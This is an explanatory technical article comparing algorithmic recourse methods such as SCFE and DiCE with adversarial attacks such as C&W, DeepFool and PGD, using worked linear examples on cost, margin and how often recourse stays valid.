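# Recourse methods and adversarial attacks compared: cost, robustness and how often recourse stays valid

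## Recourse, adversarial attacks and what it means to stay valid

An algorithmic recourse method takes an application that a machine learning model has rejected and computes a change, such as a higher salary, that would have led the model to approve it. An adversarial attack, a technique from security research, also computes a change to an input that flips the model's decision, but usually to make the model err. In one well-known case, researchers 3-D printed a turtle that an image classifier labelled a rifle.

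Recourse methods and adversarial attacks solve nearly the same optimisation problem, so researchers can directly compare how large a change to the input each one requires and how often that change still works after someone alters the model.

### A loan model with two features

Freiesleben (2021), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, gives the example of a lender whose classifier sorts applicants into "approve" and "reject" using two features, yearly salary and number of pets. Pets matter because, in the lender's past data, people with more pets repaid more often. The model rejects an applicant who earns €28,000 and has one pet. Either €1,000 more in salary or two more pets would bring her to the approval threshold.

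Freiesleben gives no formula, but a simple one fits those facts:

f(x) = salary in thousands of euros + 0.5 × number of pets − 29.5

Here x stands for the applicant's features and f(x) is the logit score, the model's raw output. The model converts the score to a probability using 1/(1 + e^(−f)), so a score of 0 means 50%, and it approves anyone whose score is above 0. The applicant scores 28 + 0.5 − 29.5 = −1, a probability of about 27%. The points that score exactly 0 form the decision boundary, which is a straight line here. Recourse is a change that takes her across that line, and the point where she ends up, x′, is called a counterfactual.

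The cost of recourse is the distance from x to x′. The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes, while the L2 norm measures the straight-line distance. Suppose €1,000 and one pet each count as one unit. In L1 the pay rise costs 1 and the pets cost 2, so the pay rise is the better option. In L2 the shortest route to the boundary combines €800 with 0.4 of a pet, at a cost of about 0.89. Nobody can follow that recommendation, because it would mean owning 1.4 pets, so the choice of distance can affect whether recourse is feasible.

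Margin is how far past the boundary the counterfactual lands. A rise of €1,000 puts the applicant on the boundary, so the margin is zero. A rise of €1,500 gives her a margin of 0.5 in logit score, but she has to find the extra €500.

### One objective behind both

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) found that changes too small for people to notice could make classifiers mislabel images, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) laid the groundwork for recourse by proposing that decision-makers tell people what would have changed the decision, for example that an applicant refused a loan on an income of £30,000 would have received it on £45,000.

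Both lines of work fit one objective:

argmin over x′ of d₁(x, x′) + λ · d₂(f(x′), target)

Here d₁ is the cost, d₂ measures how far the model's output at x′ is from the desired output, and λ sets how much that gap matters relative to cost. In the applicant's case, suppose the cost is L1, the target score is 0, and d₂ is the absolute difference between her score and 0. Each €1,000 added to her salary adds 1 to the cost and, until she reaches the target, reduces the gap by 1. If λ is below 1, the minimum is to change nothing, and she stays rejected; if λ is above 1, the minimum is a rise of exactly €1,000. No value of λ produces a larger rise, because going past the target increases both the cost and the gap.

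Another common choice makes d₂ infinite unless the decision flips, so the objective becomes finding the smallest change that flips it. Szegedy and colleagues started from a problem of this kind, finding the smallest L2 change that gives an image a chosen wrong label while keeping its pixels in range. They found it too hard to solve exactly, so they used a penalised version. Wachter and colleagues used the weighted form from the start, with d₂ as the squared gap between the model's output and the target, and raised λ until that gap was small enough.

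In *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse*, Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) wrote three recourse methods and three attacks as cases of this objective. They concluded that the implementations provide no precise way to tell the two families apart. Any real difference would have to lie outside the implementations.

### What is said to separate them

Wachter and colleagues noted the overlap, describing what one attack searches for as "a counterfactual by a different name". They also pointed to two differences. Attacks tend to make small changes to many features, while a person needs changes to only a few. Attacks on images also tend to produce results slightly outside the space of real images, whereas a counterfactual should describe a possible world.

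In one experiment, they trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and searched for counterfactuals using a squared L2 distance. The search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 for race, which the data coded as 0 or 1. They recommended the L1 norm instead, with each feature's change divided by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it typically varies. L1 favours changes to few features, and the scaling keeps the choice of units from affecting which features the search prefers to change. This distance does not by itself rule out impossible values, so they also had to fix race at 0 or 1 and run a separate search for each.

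Distance looks like a weak basis for a definition, though. Browne and Swift (2020), whom Freiesleben discusses, replied that a badly chosen distance still gives a counterfactual, only a less relevant one. They added that people have carried out attacks in the physical world, so adversarial inputs need not be impossible. They argued instead that counterfactuals change features that mean something to the person receiving the explanation, such as salary, while attacks change features that do not, such as single pixels. Freiesleben accepts their point about distance but rejects this alternative, because researchers now build attacks on loan data and counterfactuals for images. Intent cannot separate the two either, since an attacker may want realistic changes to avoid detection, and an applicant may want a counterfactual to game the system.

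Freiesleben's own answer starts from an imaginary classifier that is never wrong. If we start with a picture of a 3 and search for the nearest picture that this classifier labels a 9, we find a real 9 that looks rather like the original 3. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, because it makes no mistakes, so the two cannot be the same thing. The difference is that an adversarial example must be misclassified, meaning that the model's label differs from the input's true label, whereas a counterfactual need not be.

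The applicant's two routes to approval show the difference. If she reports two more pets than she has, the model approves her, but her ability to repay has not changed, so the approval is a mistake and the counterfactual is adversarial. Actually buying two pets would not improve her ability to repay either. A higher salary may really make her a better risk, but if a sound lender would require €30,000, approving her at €29,000 is also a mistake.

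Freiesleben offers an explanation for why the same objective mostly produces errors on images but often produces usable advice on tabular data. Real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, so the nearest input with a different label probably lies where the model saw no training data and its output is unreliable. Tables have fewer features with simpler dependencies between them, and recourse methods often add constraints that keep x′ realistic. This explanation is plausible but not backed by measurements, and Freiesleben leaves open how much of the effect a better distance function would remove. The pets example also shows that adversarial examples can occur in a table with only two columns.

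Freiesleben also distinguishes the two by how far from x each can be, but treats this as the less important of the two differences. In this account, a counterfactual must be as close to x as possible, because otherwise it includes unnecessary changes. If the suggested x′ has a different gender as well as a higher salary, the applicant will think her gender counted against her, even though the higher salary alone would have been enough. An adversarial example need only be close enough for the attacker's purpose. Some attackers prefer to go further, because adversarial examples well past the boundary transfer better to other models. The strict definition of a counterfactual rules out this extra margin.

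### Three definitions

Leemann and colleagues turn the argument into three definitions and relax one part of it. All three require that x′ lie within a distance ε of x and that the model's decision at x′ differ from its decision at x.

- Recourse meets those two conditions and nothing more. It does not have to be the closest such point.
- An adversarial example meets them, and the model's decision at x′ disagrees with the true label of x′.
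- Non-adversarial recourse meets them, and the model's decision at x′ agrees with the true label of x′.

Every adversarial example is therefore also recourse, but only because Leemann and colleagues dropped the requirement of maximal closeness to the original input. Under Freiesleben's stricter definition, an adversarial example that changes the input more than necessary is not a counterfactual.

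These definitions don't depend on which algorithm produced the point. The Carlini and Wagner attack can produce non-adversarial recourse, and a standard recourse method can produce an adversarial point, depending only on the point's true label. "Adversarial" in this sense describes a result, while "adversarial attack" describes a method. The definitions are hard to apply in practice because some inputs have no true label. For example, the formula can score a loan applicant with a negative number of pets, but nobody can say whether that applicant deserves the loan.

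### Four questions in one word

When a study reports that recourse "stays valid", it may be answering any of four questions.

In the narrowest sense, recourse is valid if the original model accepts the counterfactual. Base validity is the share of returned points that the model accepts. It can fall below 100% because a neural network's score is not a simple function of its inputs, and a search can stall before it crosses the decision boundary. Wachter and colleagues therefore restarted their search from different random points.

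Recourse that works on the original model may fail on a changed one. An applicant told to earn more needs time to do so, and by then the lender may have retrained the model on newer data or replaced it. Wachter and colleagues therefore say their advice on future decisions holds only where the model varies little over time, or where the lender keeps it "artificially frozen" for that person. Alternatively, the lender could promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a set period. Without such a promise, the relevant measure is validity after model change, which is the share of counterfactuals valid on the original model that the changed model still accepts.

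Recourse may also fail when the model stays the same but the applicant falls just short of the target, reaching €28,900 instead of €29,000. Similarly, an altered digit that fools a postal scanner's model when submitted as a data file may no longer do so after poor printing and the camera angle have shifted its pixels.

Finally, a human expert may disagree with the model's prediction. Leemann and colleagues argue that this is the realistic case in Europe, because the General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to purely automated decisions with legal effects. In their setting, a panel sees the model's score and makes the final decision, so recourse has to change the panel's decision as well as the model's output. They use simulated experts as the source of true labels and report the share of counterfactuals for which the experts' label matches the model's. Even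 real experts are an imperfect source of true labels, since some of the loans they approve end in default.

The answers can differ for a single applicant. In the table below, the changed model has a threshold €500 higher, the slip is a salary €200 below the plan or one pet fewer than planned, and the experts ignore pets and want a salary of €30,000. All numbers are invented for illustration.

| Recourse | L1 cost | Original model | Changed model | Original model after a slip | Experts |
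|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salary to €29,010 | 1.01 | accepts | rejects | rejects | reject |
| Nine more pets | 9 | accepts | accepts | accepts | reject |
| Salary to €30,100 | 2.1 | accepts | accepts | accepts | accept |

Getting nine pets has the highest cost and the largest margin, but the experts still reject her. It works with this changed model, but a model retrained to ignore pets would reject her.

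Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations in Machine Learning* (2024), a survey, sorts the literature into four separately studied categories: model changes, model multiplicity, noisy execution and input changes. These do not match the four questions above one for one. Multiplicity, as *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) explains it, arises when several models are about equally accurate, and the applicant should not suffer because of which one the lender happens to deploy. For her, the question is again whether a different model would accept her. Input changes concern whether two nearly identical applicants get similar advice, not whether the advice works for either of them. The survey has no category for agreement with the true label.

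*Generating robust counterfactual explanations* (2023) distinguishes validity after retraining from validity after slight changes to the counterfactual's own features. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) addresses model changes, which it contrasts with "noisy counterfactuals".

Percentages from such studies cannot be pooled, because validity after retraining and validity after small errors in carrying out the recourse are different measures. The denominators also differ. Suppose one method returns 100 counterfactuals, the original model accepts 60, and a retrained model still accepts 54 of those. Its validity after the model change is 54 out of 60, or 90%. Another method also returns 100, of which 95 are valid at first and 76 of those remain valid after retraining. Its validity is lower, at 76 out of 95, or 80%, but its advice still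 works for 22 more people.

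## How each method searches and where it stops

How much margin a counterfactual has depends on where the search that produced it stopped. SCFE, DiCE, C&W, DeepFool and PGD all follow a gradient, the list of slopes showing how fast a quantity changes as each feature increases. They differ in what they optimise and in when they stop. A small linear model is enough to see the differences:

f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

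The applicant starts at (0, 0), with a logit score of −5 and an approval probability of about 0.7%. The gradient of the score is (3, 4) everywhere, with length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Moving a distance of 1 in that direction therefore raises the score by 5 and brings the applicant to the boundary at (0.6, 0.8). This is the smallest L2 change that reaches the boundary, and each further unit of logit margin requires at least another 0.2 of L2 distance.

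### SCFE: a target score and a weight on distance

SCFE stands for Score CounterFactual Explanations, the name that Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, use for the method of Wachter and colleagues. It minimises

(f(x′) − s)² + λ · d(x, x′)

Here s is the target score, and λ is the weight on distance. Wachter and colleagues instead put λ on the squared gap between the model's score and the target, so they raised it as the search went on. In the version above, lowering λ has the same effect. Pawelczyk and colleagues moved λ to the distance term but kept the instruction to raise it, which would pull the counterfactual back towards the starting point.

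The search starts at a random x′, computes the gradient of the whole objective there and takes a step that lowers the objective. Wachter and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each step, but found that any optimiser able to train the classifier worked about equally well.

For a linear score with weights w and a squared L2 distance, the answer is available without a search. Write δ for the change x′ − x, and m = s − f(x) for the increase in score that the applicant needs. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

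(w·δ − m) w + λδ = 0

so δ must be a multiple of w. Solving for that multiple gives

δ = m w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

This is the closed-form solution of Pawelczyk and colleagues in simpler notation. It leaves the score short of the target by mλ / (λ + ‖w‖²), which is zero only when λ is zero.

In the example with s = 0, m is 5 and ‖w‖² is 25. As λ approaches 0, the counterfactual approaches (0.6, 0.8), with a cost of 1.00 and a logit of 0. With λ fixed at 0.1, the search stops at about (0.598, 0.797), where the logit is −0.02. The model rejects that point, although a change 0.4% longer would reach the boundary.

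Leemann and colleagues ran SCFE this way in their experiments, with λ set to 0.1, the search over λ switched off and 100 Adam steps. The shortfall is larger where the score is less steep. The loan applicant from the salary-and-pets model needs to raise her logit by 1, and that model's ‖w‖² is 1.25. With the same λ, SCFE would recommend €741 more in salary and 0.37 more pets, which would leave her logit at −0.07.

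Raising the target s fixes this. With s = 0.1 and λ still at 0.1, the counterfactual in the two-feature example has a logit of 0.08, so the model accepts it. With s = 2 and λ near 0, the counterfactual is (0.84, 1.12), at a cost of 1.40.

The distance function changes the direction of the recourse more than its margin. Minimizing L1 distance puts the whole change into x₂, because x₂ raises the score more per unit. With s = 0, the counterfactual lands near (0, 1.25). Its L1 distance is 1.25, compared with 1.40 for (0.6, 0.8), but its L2 distance is larger. The rest of the example uses L2 unless otherwise stated.

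### C&W: a constant that has to be large enough

The C&W attack also adds a distance to a weighted loss, but the loss has a different shape. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, minimised

‖x′ − x‖² + c · max( [largest Zᵢ(x′) for i ≠ t] − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

where Zᵢ is the model's raw score for class i, and t is the class the attacker wants. With only two classes, f is the difference between their raw scores, and the loss simplifies to max(−f(x′), −κ). It falls by 1 for each unit that the score rises, until the score reaches κ, and is flat from there on.

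Carlini and Wagner also had to keep pixels between 0 and 1. They wrote each pixel as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which stays in that range for any u, and optimised u. The example leaves this step out.

If κ = 0 and the search has moved a distance t along the gradient, the objective up to the boundary is t² + c(5 − 5t), which is smallest at t = 2.5c. With c = 0.3, the search converges to t = 0.75, the point (0.45, 0.60), where the logit is −1.25. Running it for longer doesn't help, because this is the true minimum. Once c reaches 0.4, the minimum is on the boundary at (0.6, 0.8), and it stays there for any larger c.

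The slope of SCFE's squared gap shrinks to zero near the target, so any penalty on distance, however small, stops the search short of the target. The slope of the C&W loss stays constant all the way to the target, so a finite c is enough to reach it.

How large c must be depends on the model. For a linear score, the threshold is

c = 2(κ − f(x)) / ‖w‖²

which is 0.4 in the example but 1.6 for the loan applicant. Leemann and colleagues fixed c at 1. That is enough for the example, but it would give the loan applicant only €500 more in salary and a quarter of a pet, and leave her at a logit of −0.375.

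Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by searching for c. In their tests of different losses, they ran 20 rounds of binary search, with 10,000 optimiser steps for each value. They recommended the smallest c that produces the wanted class. This choice gave a change within 5% of the best one found for any c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98% of cases. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1. Above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The linear example doesn't show these oversized changes, because the steepest route to its boundary is also the shortest. On a neural network, a large c makes the first steps follow whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, with little weight given to distance.

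The attack's use of logits also affects its search. Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses, some of them based on probabilities. A probability barely changes while the model is very confident, so c must be very large to start the search, and it is then far too large near the boundary. For one of these losses, the average c was about a million.

The confidence parameter κ sets the margin. With κ = 1, the search continues until the logit reaches 1, provided c is at least 0.48. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their attacks but note that a higher value produces more confident misclassifications. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks, notes that a slight further change may undo a result found with κ = 0.

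Even rounding can matter at such a small margin. Pixel values must be whole numbers, and Carlini and Wagner found that rounding to them slightly degraded the result. When they needed to restore it, they changed one pixel at a time until the attack worked again. A recommendation of 1.4 pets has the same problem because it must also be rounded.

### DiCE: a hinge and a reward for variety

DiCE, short for Diverse Counterfactual Explanations, produces several options for the same applicant. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, minimised the following over k counterfactuals at once:

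(1/k) Σ max(0, 1 − f(x′ᵢ)) + (λ₁/k) Σ d(x, x′ᵢ) − λ₂ · det(K)

The first term is a hinge loss, which falls steadily until the score reaches 1 (a probability of about 73%) and is zero from there on. For a two-class model, this is the C&W loss with κ = 1, apart from an added constant that doesn't move the minimum. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), which documents a software library of attacks, writes the C&W loss in this hinge form, with κ in place of the 1. So a recourse method and an attack share a loss function, but their designers chose different margins.

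Mothilal and colleagues chose the hinge loss to prevent needlessly large changes. A loss that penalises the gap between the predicted probability and 1 never reaches zero, because a probability of exactly 1 needs an infinite logit, so further changes keep reducing it. They found that features such as income could rise to their maximum values with this kind of loss, and that the hinge loss prevented this.

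With an L2 distance and a small enough λ₁, the hinge loss leads a single counterfactual to (0.72, 0.96), which has a logit of 1 and a cost of 1.20. For numerical features, DiCE itself uses the scaled L1 distance of Wachter and colleagues, averaged over the features. If both features have a median absolute deviation of 1, the lowest-cost single counterfactual under that distance is (0, 1.5), which also has a logit of 1.

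The last term rewards variety. K is a table of similarities between the counterfactuals, where each entry is 1/(1 + the distance between a pair). For two counterfactuals a distance D apart, its determinant is

det(K) = 1 − 1/(1 + D)²

DiCE's diversity term is 0 when the two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. With the weights Mothilal and colleagues used, λ₁ = 0.5 and λ₂ = 1, offering (0, 1.5) twice gives an objective of 0.375. Replacing one copy with (2, 0) lowers it to −0.43, so DiCE selects the varied pair. Both points have a logit of 1, but the L1 cost is 1.5 for (0, 1.5) and 2 for (2, 0).

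The variety term can also add margin. Suppose x₂ were the only feature and f(x) = 4x₂ − 5. Two counterfactuals could then differ only if one moved x₂ further than the other. With the same weights, and ignoring DiCE's rescaling of features to between 0 and 1, the first stops at x₂ = 1.5, where the logit is 1, and the second at x₂ = 2.5, where it is 5. An applicant who receives one of the two at random may get a margin of 1 or 5.

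Leemann and colleagues chose at random between two counterfactuals. They also stopped the search after 100 steps, whereas Mothilal and colleagues allowed up to 5,000 and stopped earlier only if the loss had converged and the counterfactual was valid. With their settings, Mothilal and colleagues found that nearly 100% of the requested counterfactuals were valid and distinct on four datasets. But DiCE's options were further from the original applicants than those of comparable searches that did not reward variety.

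DiCE can change a counterfactual again after the search has finished. During the search, it gives each category of a feature such as marital status a fractional value, and afterwards it keeps only the category with the largest value. An optional step then resets numerical features that changed only slightly to their original values, one at a time, stopping before the decision would flip back. For example, if a counterfactual is at (0.2, 1.35) and the change in x₁ counts as slight, this step resets x₁ to 0, which reduces the L1 cost by 0.2 and the logit from 1 to 0.4. The final margin can therefore be smaller than the one in the loss function.

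### DeepFool: a jump to the boundary and 2% more

DeepFool needs no weight to balance distance against the decision. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, treated the model as linear around the current point, computed the shortest step to the boundary of that linear model, and repeated this until the decision flipped. Each step is

r = − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

where ∇f(x) is the gradient of the score. In the example, the first step is (5/25) × (3, 4) = (0.6, 0.8), and it reaches the boundary exactly. DeepFool then multiplies the total change by 1 + η. With η = 0.02, the counterfactual lands at (0.612, 0.816), with a logit of 0.1 and a cost of 1.02.

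Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues added this overshoot because the steps often converge to a point on the boundary without crossing it. A curved score with one feature, f(x) = √x − 2, shows how. Starting from x = 1, the steps lead to 3, then 3.93, then 3.9997, always short of the boundary at 4. Increasing the total change of 3 by 2% gives x = 4.06, which is on the approved side.

When the score gets steeper along the search path, the first step can overshoot the boundary. With f(x) = x² − 4, it goes from 1 to 2.5, well past the boundary at 2, and the search stops because the decision has flipped. Nearly all of that margin comes from the score's curvature rather than from η.

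Because the overshoot is a percentage of the change, applicants who start further from the decision boundary get more margin. In a linear model, a 2% overshoot moves an applicant who starts at a logit of −5 to 0.1, and one who starts at −1 to 0.02. SCFE's s and C&W's κ would give both applicants the same margin.

DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest change when the boundary is curved, because each step uses only the model's slope at the current point. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner measured an average L2 change of 2.11 for DeepFool and 1.36 for their own attack when they chose the easiest wrong label for each digit. The two attacks differ by only 2% in the example because its boundary is straight.

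### PGD: a fixed number of steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches within a fixed limit for the change that most increases the model's loss, whereas C&W and DeepFool search for the smallest change that flips the decision. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, calls PGD bounded and the other two unbounded. The names can mislead, because unbounded attacks have no fixed limit but still try to keep the change small.

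Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used PGD both to attack models and to train more robust ones. Its update is

x′ ← Π( x′ + α · sign(∇L(x′, y)) )

L is the model's loss on the label y, usually cross-entropy, which rises as the model assigns y a lower probability. For a rejected applicant, y is "reject", so PGD makes rejection as unlikely as it can. The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so each step moves every feature with a non-zero slope by exactly α. The projection Π then brings any feature that has moved more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The update does not measure cost within the limit or check whether the decision has flipped.

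If PGD starts at the applicant's own position with α = 0.1, ten steps and ε = 2, the values Leemann and colleagues used, each step raises both features by 0.1 and adds 0.7 to the logit. After seven steps the logit is −0.1. The eighth step crosses the boundary, landing at (0.8, 0.8) with a logit of 0.6 and a cost of 1.13. PGD takes two more steps and ends at (1, 1), with a logit of 2 and a cost of 1.41.

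The number of steps determined the margin here. PGD would have failed with seven steps, while twenty would have taken it to (2, 2) and a logit of 9, at twice the cost. The radius had no effect because ten steps of 0.1 can move a feature by at most 1. A radius of 0.5 would have held the point at (0.5, 0.5), where the logit is −1.5 and the applicant is still rejected.

Mądry and colleagues chose settings in which the steps add up to more than the radius, so the radius could limit the search. On MNIST, they used 40 steps of 0.01 with a radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained with seven steps of 2 and a radius of 8, on a pixel scale from 0 to 255.

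They also started PGD from a random point within the radius. The example leaves this out because, with a radius of 2, the search could start at (−2, −2), and ten steps would take it only to (−1, −1), where the logit is −12. In their experiments, 100,000 random restarts on each of five images reached very similar final losses, but the end points were about as far apart as random points within the radius. Which end point the search reaches matters little to an attacker, but it would matter to an applicant because each one is a different set of instructions.

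Leemann and colleagues adapted PGD for recourse by adding a distance term, weighted 0.1, to the objective it optimizes. The example uses the original PGD, without that term.

### Actionable Recourse: a search over a grid

Actionable Recourse (AR), described in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2018), lists realistic values for each feature that a person can change. It then uses an integer programming solver, which optimises over whole-number choices, rather than gradient steps. The solver finds the lowest-cost combination with a score of at least 0, or proves that none exists. Any margin above 0 comes from the spacing between the listed values. If x₁ cannot change and x₂ can change only in steps of 0.5, then x₂ = 1 leaves the logit at −1, so AR recommends 1.5, with a logit of 1. With steps of 0.25, it recommends 1.25, which is exactly on the boundary.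 AR accepts that point because it counts a score of exactly 0 as an approval, but a lender that requires a score above 0 would reject it.

### The landing points compared

The table lists where each gradient-based method stops, in order of logit score. "λ → 0" means that λ is close enough to zero to ignore. The hinge row is for a single counterfactual with an L2 distance.

| Method and settings | Landing point | Logit | L1 cost | L2 cost |
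|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W, κ = 0, c = 0.3 | (0.45, 0.60) | −1.25 | 1.05 | 0.75 |
| SCFE, s = 0, λ = 0.1 | (0.598, 0.797) | −0.02 | 1.39 | 0.996 |
| SCFE, s = 0, λ → 0 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| C&W, κ = 0, c ≥ 0.4 | (0.60, 0.80) | 0 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| DeepFool, η = 0.02 | (0.612, 0.816) | 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.02 |
| PGD, stopped once the decision flips | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.6 | 1.60 | 1.13 |
| DiCE's hinge | (0.72, 0.96) | 1 | 1.68 | 1.20 |
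| SCFE, s = 2, λ → 0 | (0.84, 1.12) | 2 | 1.96 | 1.40 |
| PGD, ten steps of 0.1 | (1.00, 1.00) | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 |

In the first two rows, an attack and a recourse method each failed because the penalty on distance outweighed the loss. The two rows with a logit of exactly 0 are borderline, since a lender that approves only scores above 0 would reject them. In practice, an optimiser takes finite steps and usually ends slightly to one side of the boundary.

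PGD with ten steps has a cost 41% higher than SCFE with s = 0, almost entirely because it goes further past the decision boundary, not because attacks and recourse differ. SCFE with s = 2 reaches the same logit as PGD at a cost of 1.40, so PGD's less direct route adds only about 0.01. This addition is small because the two weights, 3 and 4, are similar. If they were 5 and 0.1, moving both features equally would cost about 39% more than the shortest route to the same score.

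An attack and a recourse method can also stop at the same point. C&W with κ = 2 and c of at least 0.56 stops at (0.84, 1.12), as does SCFE with s = 2. In this example, the margin depends on the settings, not on whether the method is called "recourse" or "attack".

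## When the two families give the same answer

Methods that solve equivalent problems can still return different points because of their settings. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) called counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples "formally equivalent". Pawelczyk and colleagues asked when SCFE returns the same point as C&W or DeepFool, and how far apart the points can otherwise be. The final version of their analysis appeared in 2022 at AISTATS, a conference on machine learning and statistics.

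### One direction, three lengths

The analysis treats the model as linear near the applicant, with score f(x) = w·x + b, where w is the gradient at the applicant's position. This is exact everywhere for logistic regression, but for a neural network it is a good approximation only while the change is small enough that the gradient barely varies.

With a squared L2 distance, Pawelczyk and colleagues write the SCFE change as

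δ = m (wwᵀ + λI)⁻¹ w

Here m = s − f(x) is again the increase in score that the applicant needs, wwᵀ is the table of products of every pair of weights, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Multiplying w by the matrix in brackets only stretches it, by a factor of ‖w‖² + λ, so the inverse shrinks it by the same factor. This gives the SCFE formula from the previous section:

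δ = m w / (‖w‖² + λ)

The other two methods have solutions of the same kind:

- DeepFool: δ = −f(x) w / ‖w‖²
- C&W: δ = c w, until the decision flips

All three changes are multiples of w, so they lie along the gradient and differ only in size. In the two-feature model f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5, each method adds 3 units to x₁ for every 4 it adds to x₂.

Pawelczyk and colleagues use a different convention for the constant c from the one in the worked example above. They give the favourable class a score of f and the unfavourable class a score of −f, so the difference between the scores is 2f and c has twice the effect. Their c = 0.2 is equivalent to c = 0.4 in that example.

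### When the lengths match

When s = 0, SCFE approaches the DeepFool formula as λ shrinks towards 0. λ cannot be exactly 0, because SCFE would then ignore distance and every point on the boundary would be an equally good answer. If λ is close to 0 but the target s is not, the SCFE and DeepFool points are |s|/‖w‖ apart. In the example, s = 2 gives a gap of 2/5 = 0.4, the difference between costs of 1.40 and 1.00.

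A fixed positive λ can also give an exact match if the target s offsets the shortfall. This requires s = −λf(x)/‖w‖², which is 0.02 in the example when λ is 0.1. The required s depends on the applicant's starting score, so no single value works for everyone. The formula also leaves out DeepFool's 2% overshoot, which a single s couldn't match either.

For C&W, the published condition for agreement is that λ shrinks towards 0 and c = m/‖w‖². In the example with s = 0, this gives c = 0.2, and both methods stop at (0.6, 0.8). But the condition is stricter than necessary, because any larger c gives the same point. The solution δ = c w holds only until the decision flips. With c = 1, that formula would move the applicant to (3, 4), at a logit of 20, but the true minimum is still (0.6, 0.8).

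The condition also fails for targets above 0. For a target of s = 2, it gives c = 0.28, which should put both methods at (0.84, 1.12). SCFE lands there, but C&W stops at (0.6, 0.8) unless κ rises with s.

Readers may also come across another condition for λ. In a 2021 preprint of the paper, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave the "optimal" value as

λ* = ‖w‖² / (‖w‖² − 1)

This is a mistake, and it comes from one missing factor. The Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard identity for inverting matrices of this form, gives

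(wwᵀ + λI)⁻¹ = (1/λ) (I − wwᵀ / (λ + ‖w‖²))

The preprint's simplification omits the factor 1/λ, so its SCFE change is λ times the correct length. Setting the score increase from this incorrect change equal to m gives λ‖w‖² = λ + ‖w‖², whose solution is λ*.

Putting λ* into the correct formula leaves the applicant short of the target by m/‖w‖². In the two-feature example, λ* is about 1.04 and the search stops at a logit of −0.2. The loan applicant with one pet falls much further short. For her model λ* is 5, and SCFE would recommend €160 more in salary and 0.08 of a pet, which would raise her logit only from −1 to −0.8. When ‖w‖² is below 1, λ* is negative, as noted in the preprint. A negative λ rewards distance instead of penalising it, and at that value the objective has no minimum.

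The published version restores the missing factor and drops λ*. With a fixed target, SCFE approaches that target only as λ approaches 0.

### The distance bounds

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper limits on how far apart the points can be. For SCFE and C&W, the limit is

‖x_SCFE − x_C&W‖ ≤ ‖ (m/λ)(I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − cI ‖ · ‖w‖

The DeepFool limit replaces −c with f(x)/‖w‖². Both limits depend on λ, the length of the gradient, and the gap between the applicant's score and the target. The C&W limit also depends on c, and the DeepFool limit also depends on the applicant's score itself.

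These limits can be very loose. The norm of the matrix is the most by which it can stretch any vector, including vectors at right angles to w, although neither method moves in those directions. Along w the matrix multiplies by m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c, but at right angles to w it multiplies by m/λ − c, which grows without limit as λ shrinks. In the example with s = 0, λ = 0.1 and c = 0.2, the two points are 0.004 apart and the bound is 249. The bound is therefore least informative where the methods agree best, and the exact distance along w is more useful:

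|m/(λ + ‖w‖²) − c| · ‖w‖

### Searches that stay close to real data

The paper compares a second pair of methods, which do not follow the gradient. C-CHVAE is a recourse method that uses a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress data into short codes and rebuild it from them. It searches near the applicant's code and widens the search until it finds a code that decodes into an accepted applicant. NAE, short for natural adversarial example, is an attack by Zhao, Dua and Singh that searches the same way with a different kind of generative network. Both methods are designed to produce a counterfactual that resembles real data.

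If both methods use the same networks and may change every feature, their objectives are identical, but their answers can still differ because each samples codes at random. Pawelczyk and colleagues prove that the distance between the answers is at most L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the radii at which the two searches succeed and L is the largest factor by which the decoder can stretch a distance. The two answers can be within this limit and still lie on opposite sides of the applicant, so the limit is not strong evidence that they are alike.

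### Measurements on three datasets

Pawelczyk and colleagues first trained a logistic regression on 5,000 artificial points from two overlapping clusters. In a plot of a few test points, SCFE and DeepFool gave exactly the same answers, and C&W's were close to them. The answers were more alike for points near the decision boundary.

They then turned to three real datasets:

- Adult has 48,842 people, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year.
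- COMPAS, in the version they used, has 10,000 defendants, and the model predicts whether to release each on bail.
- German Credit has 1,000 credit applications, and the model predicts whether the applicant qualifies.

They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on each dataset, with accuracies of 71% to 85%. All methods used the L2 distance and could change any feature, even age or race.

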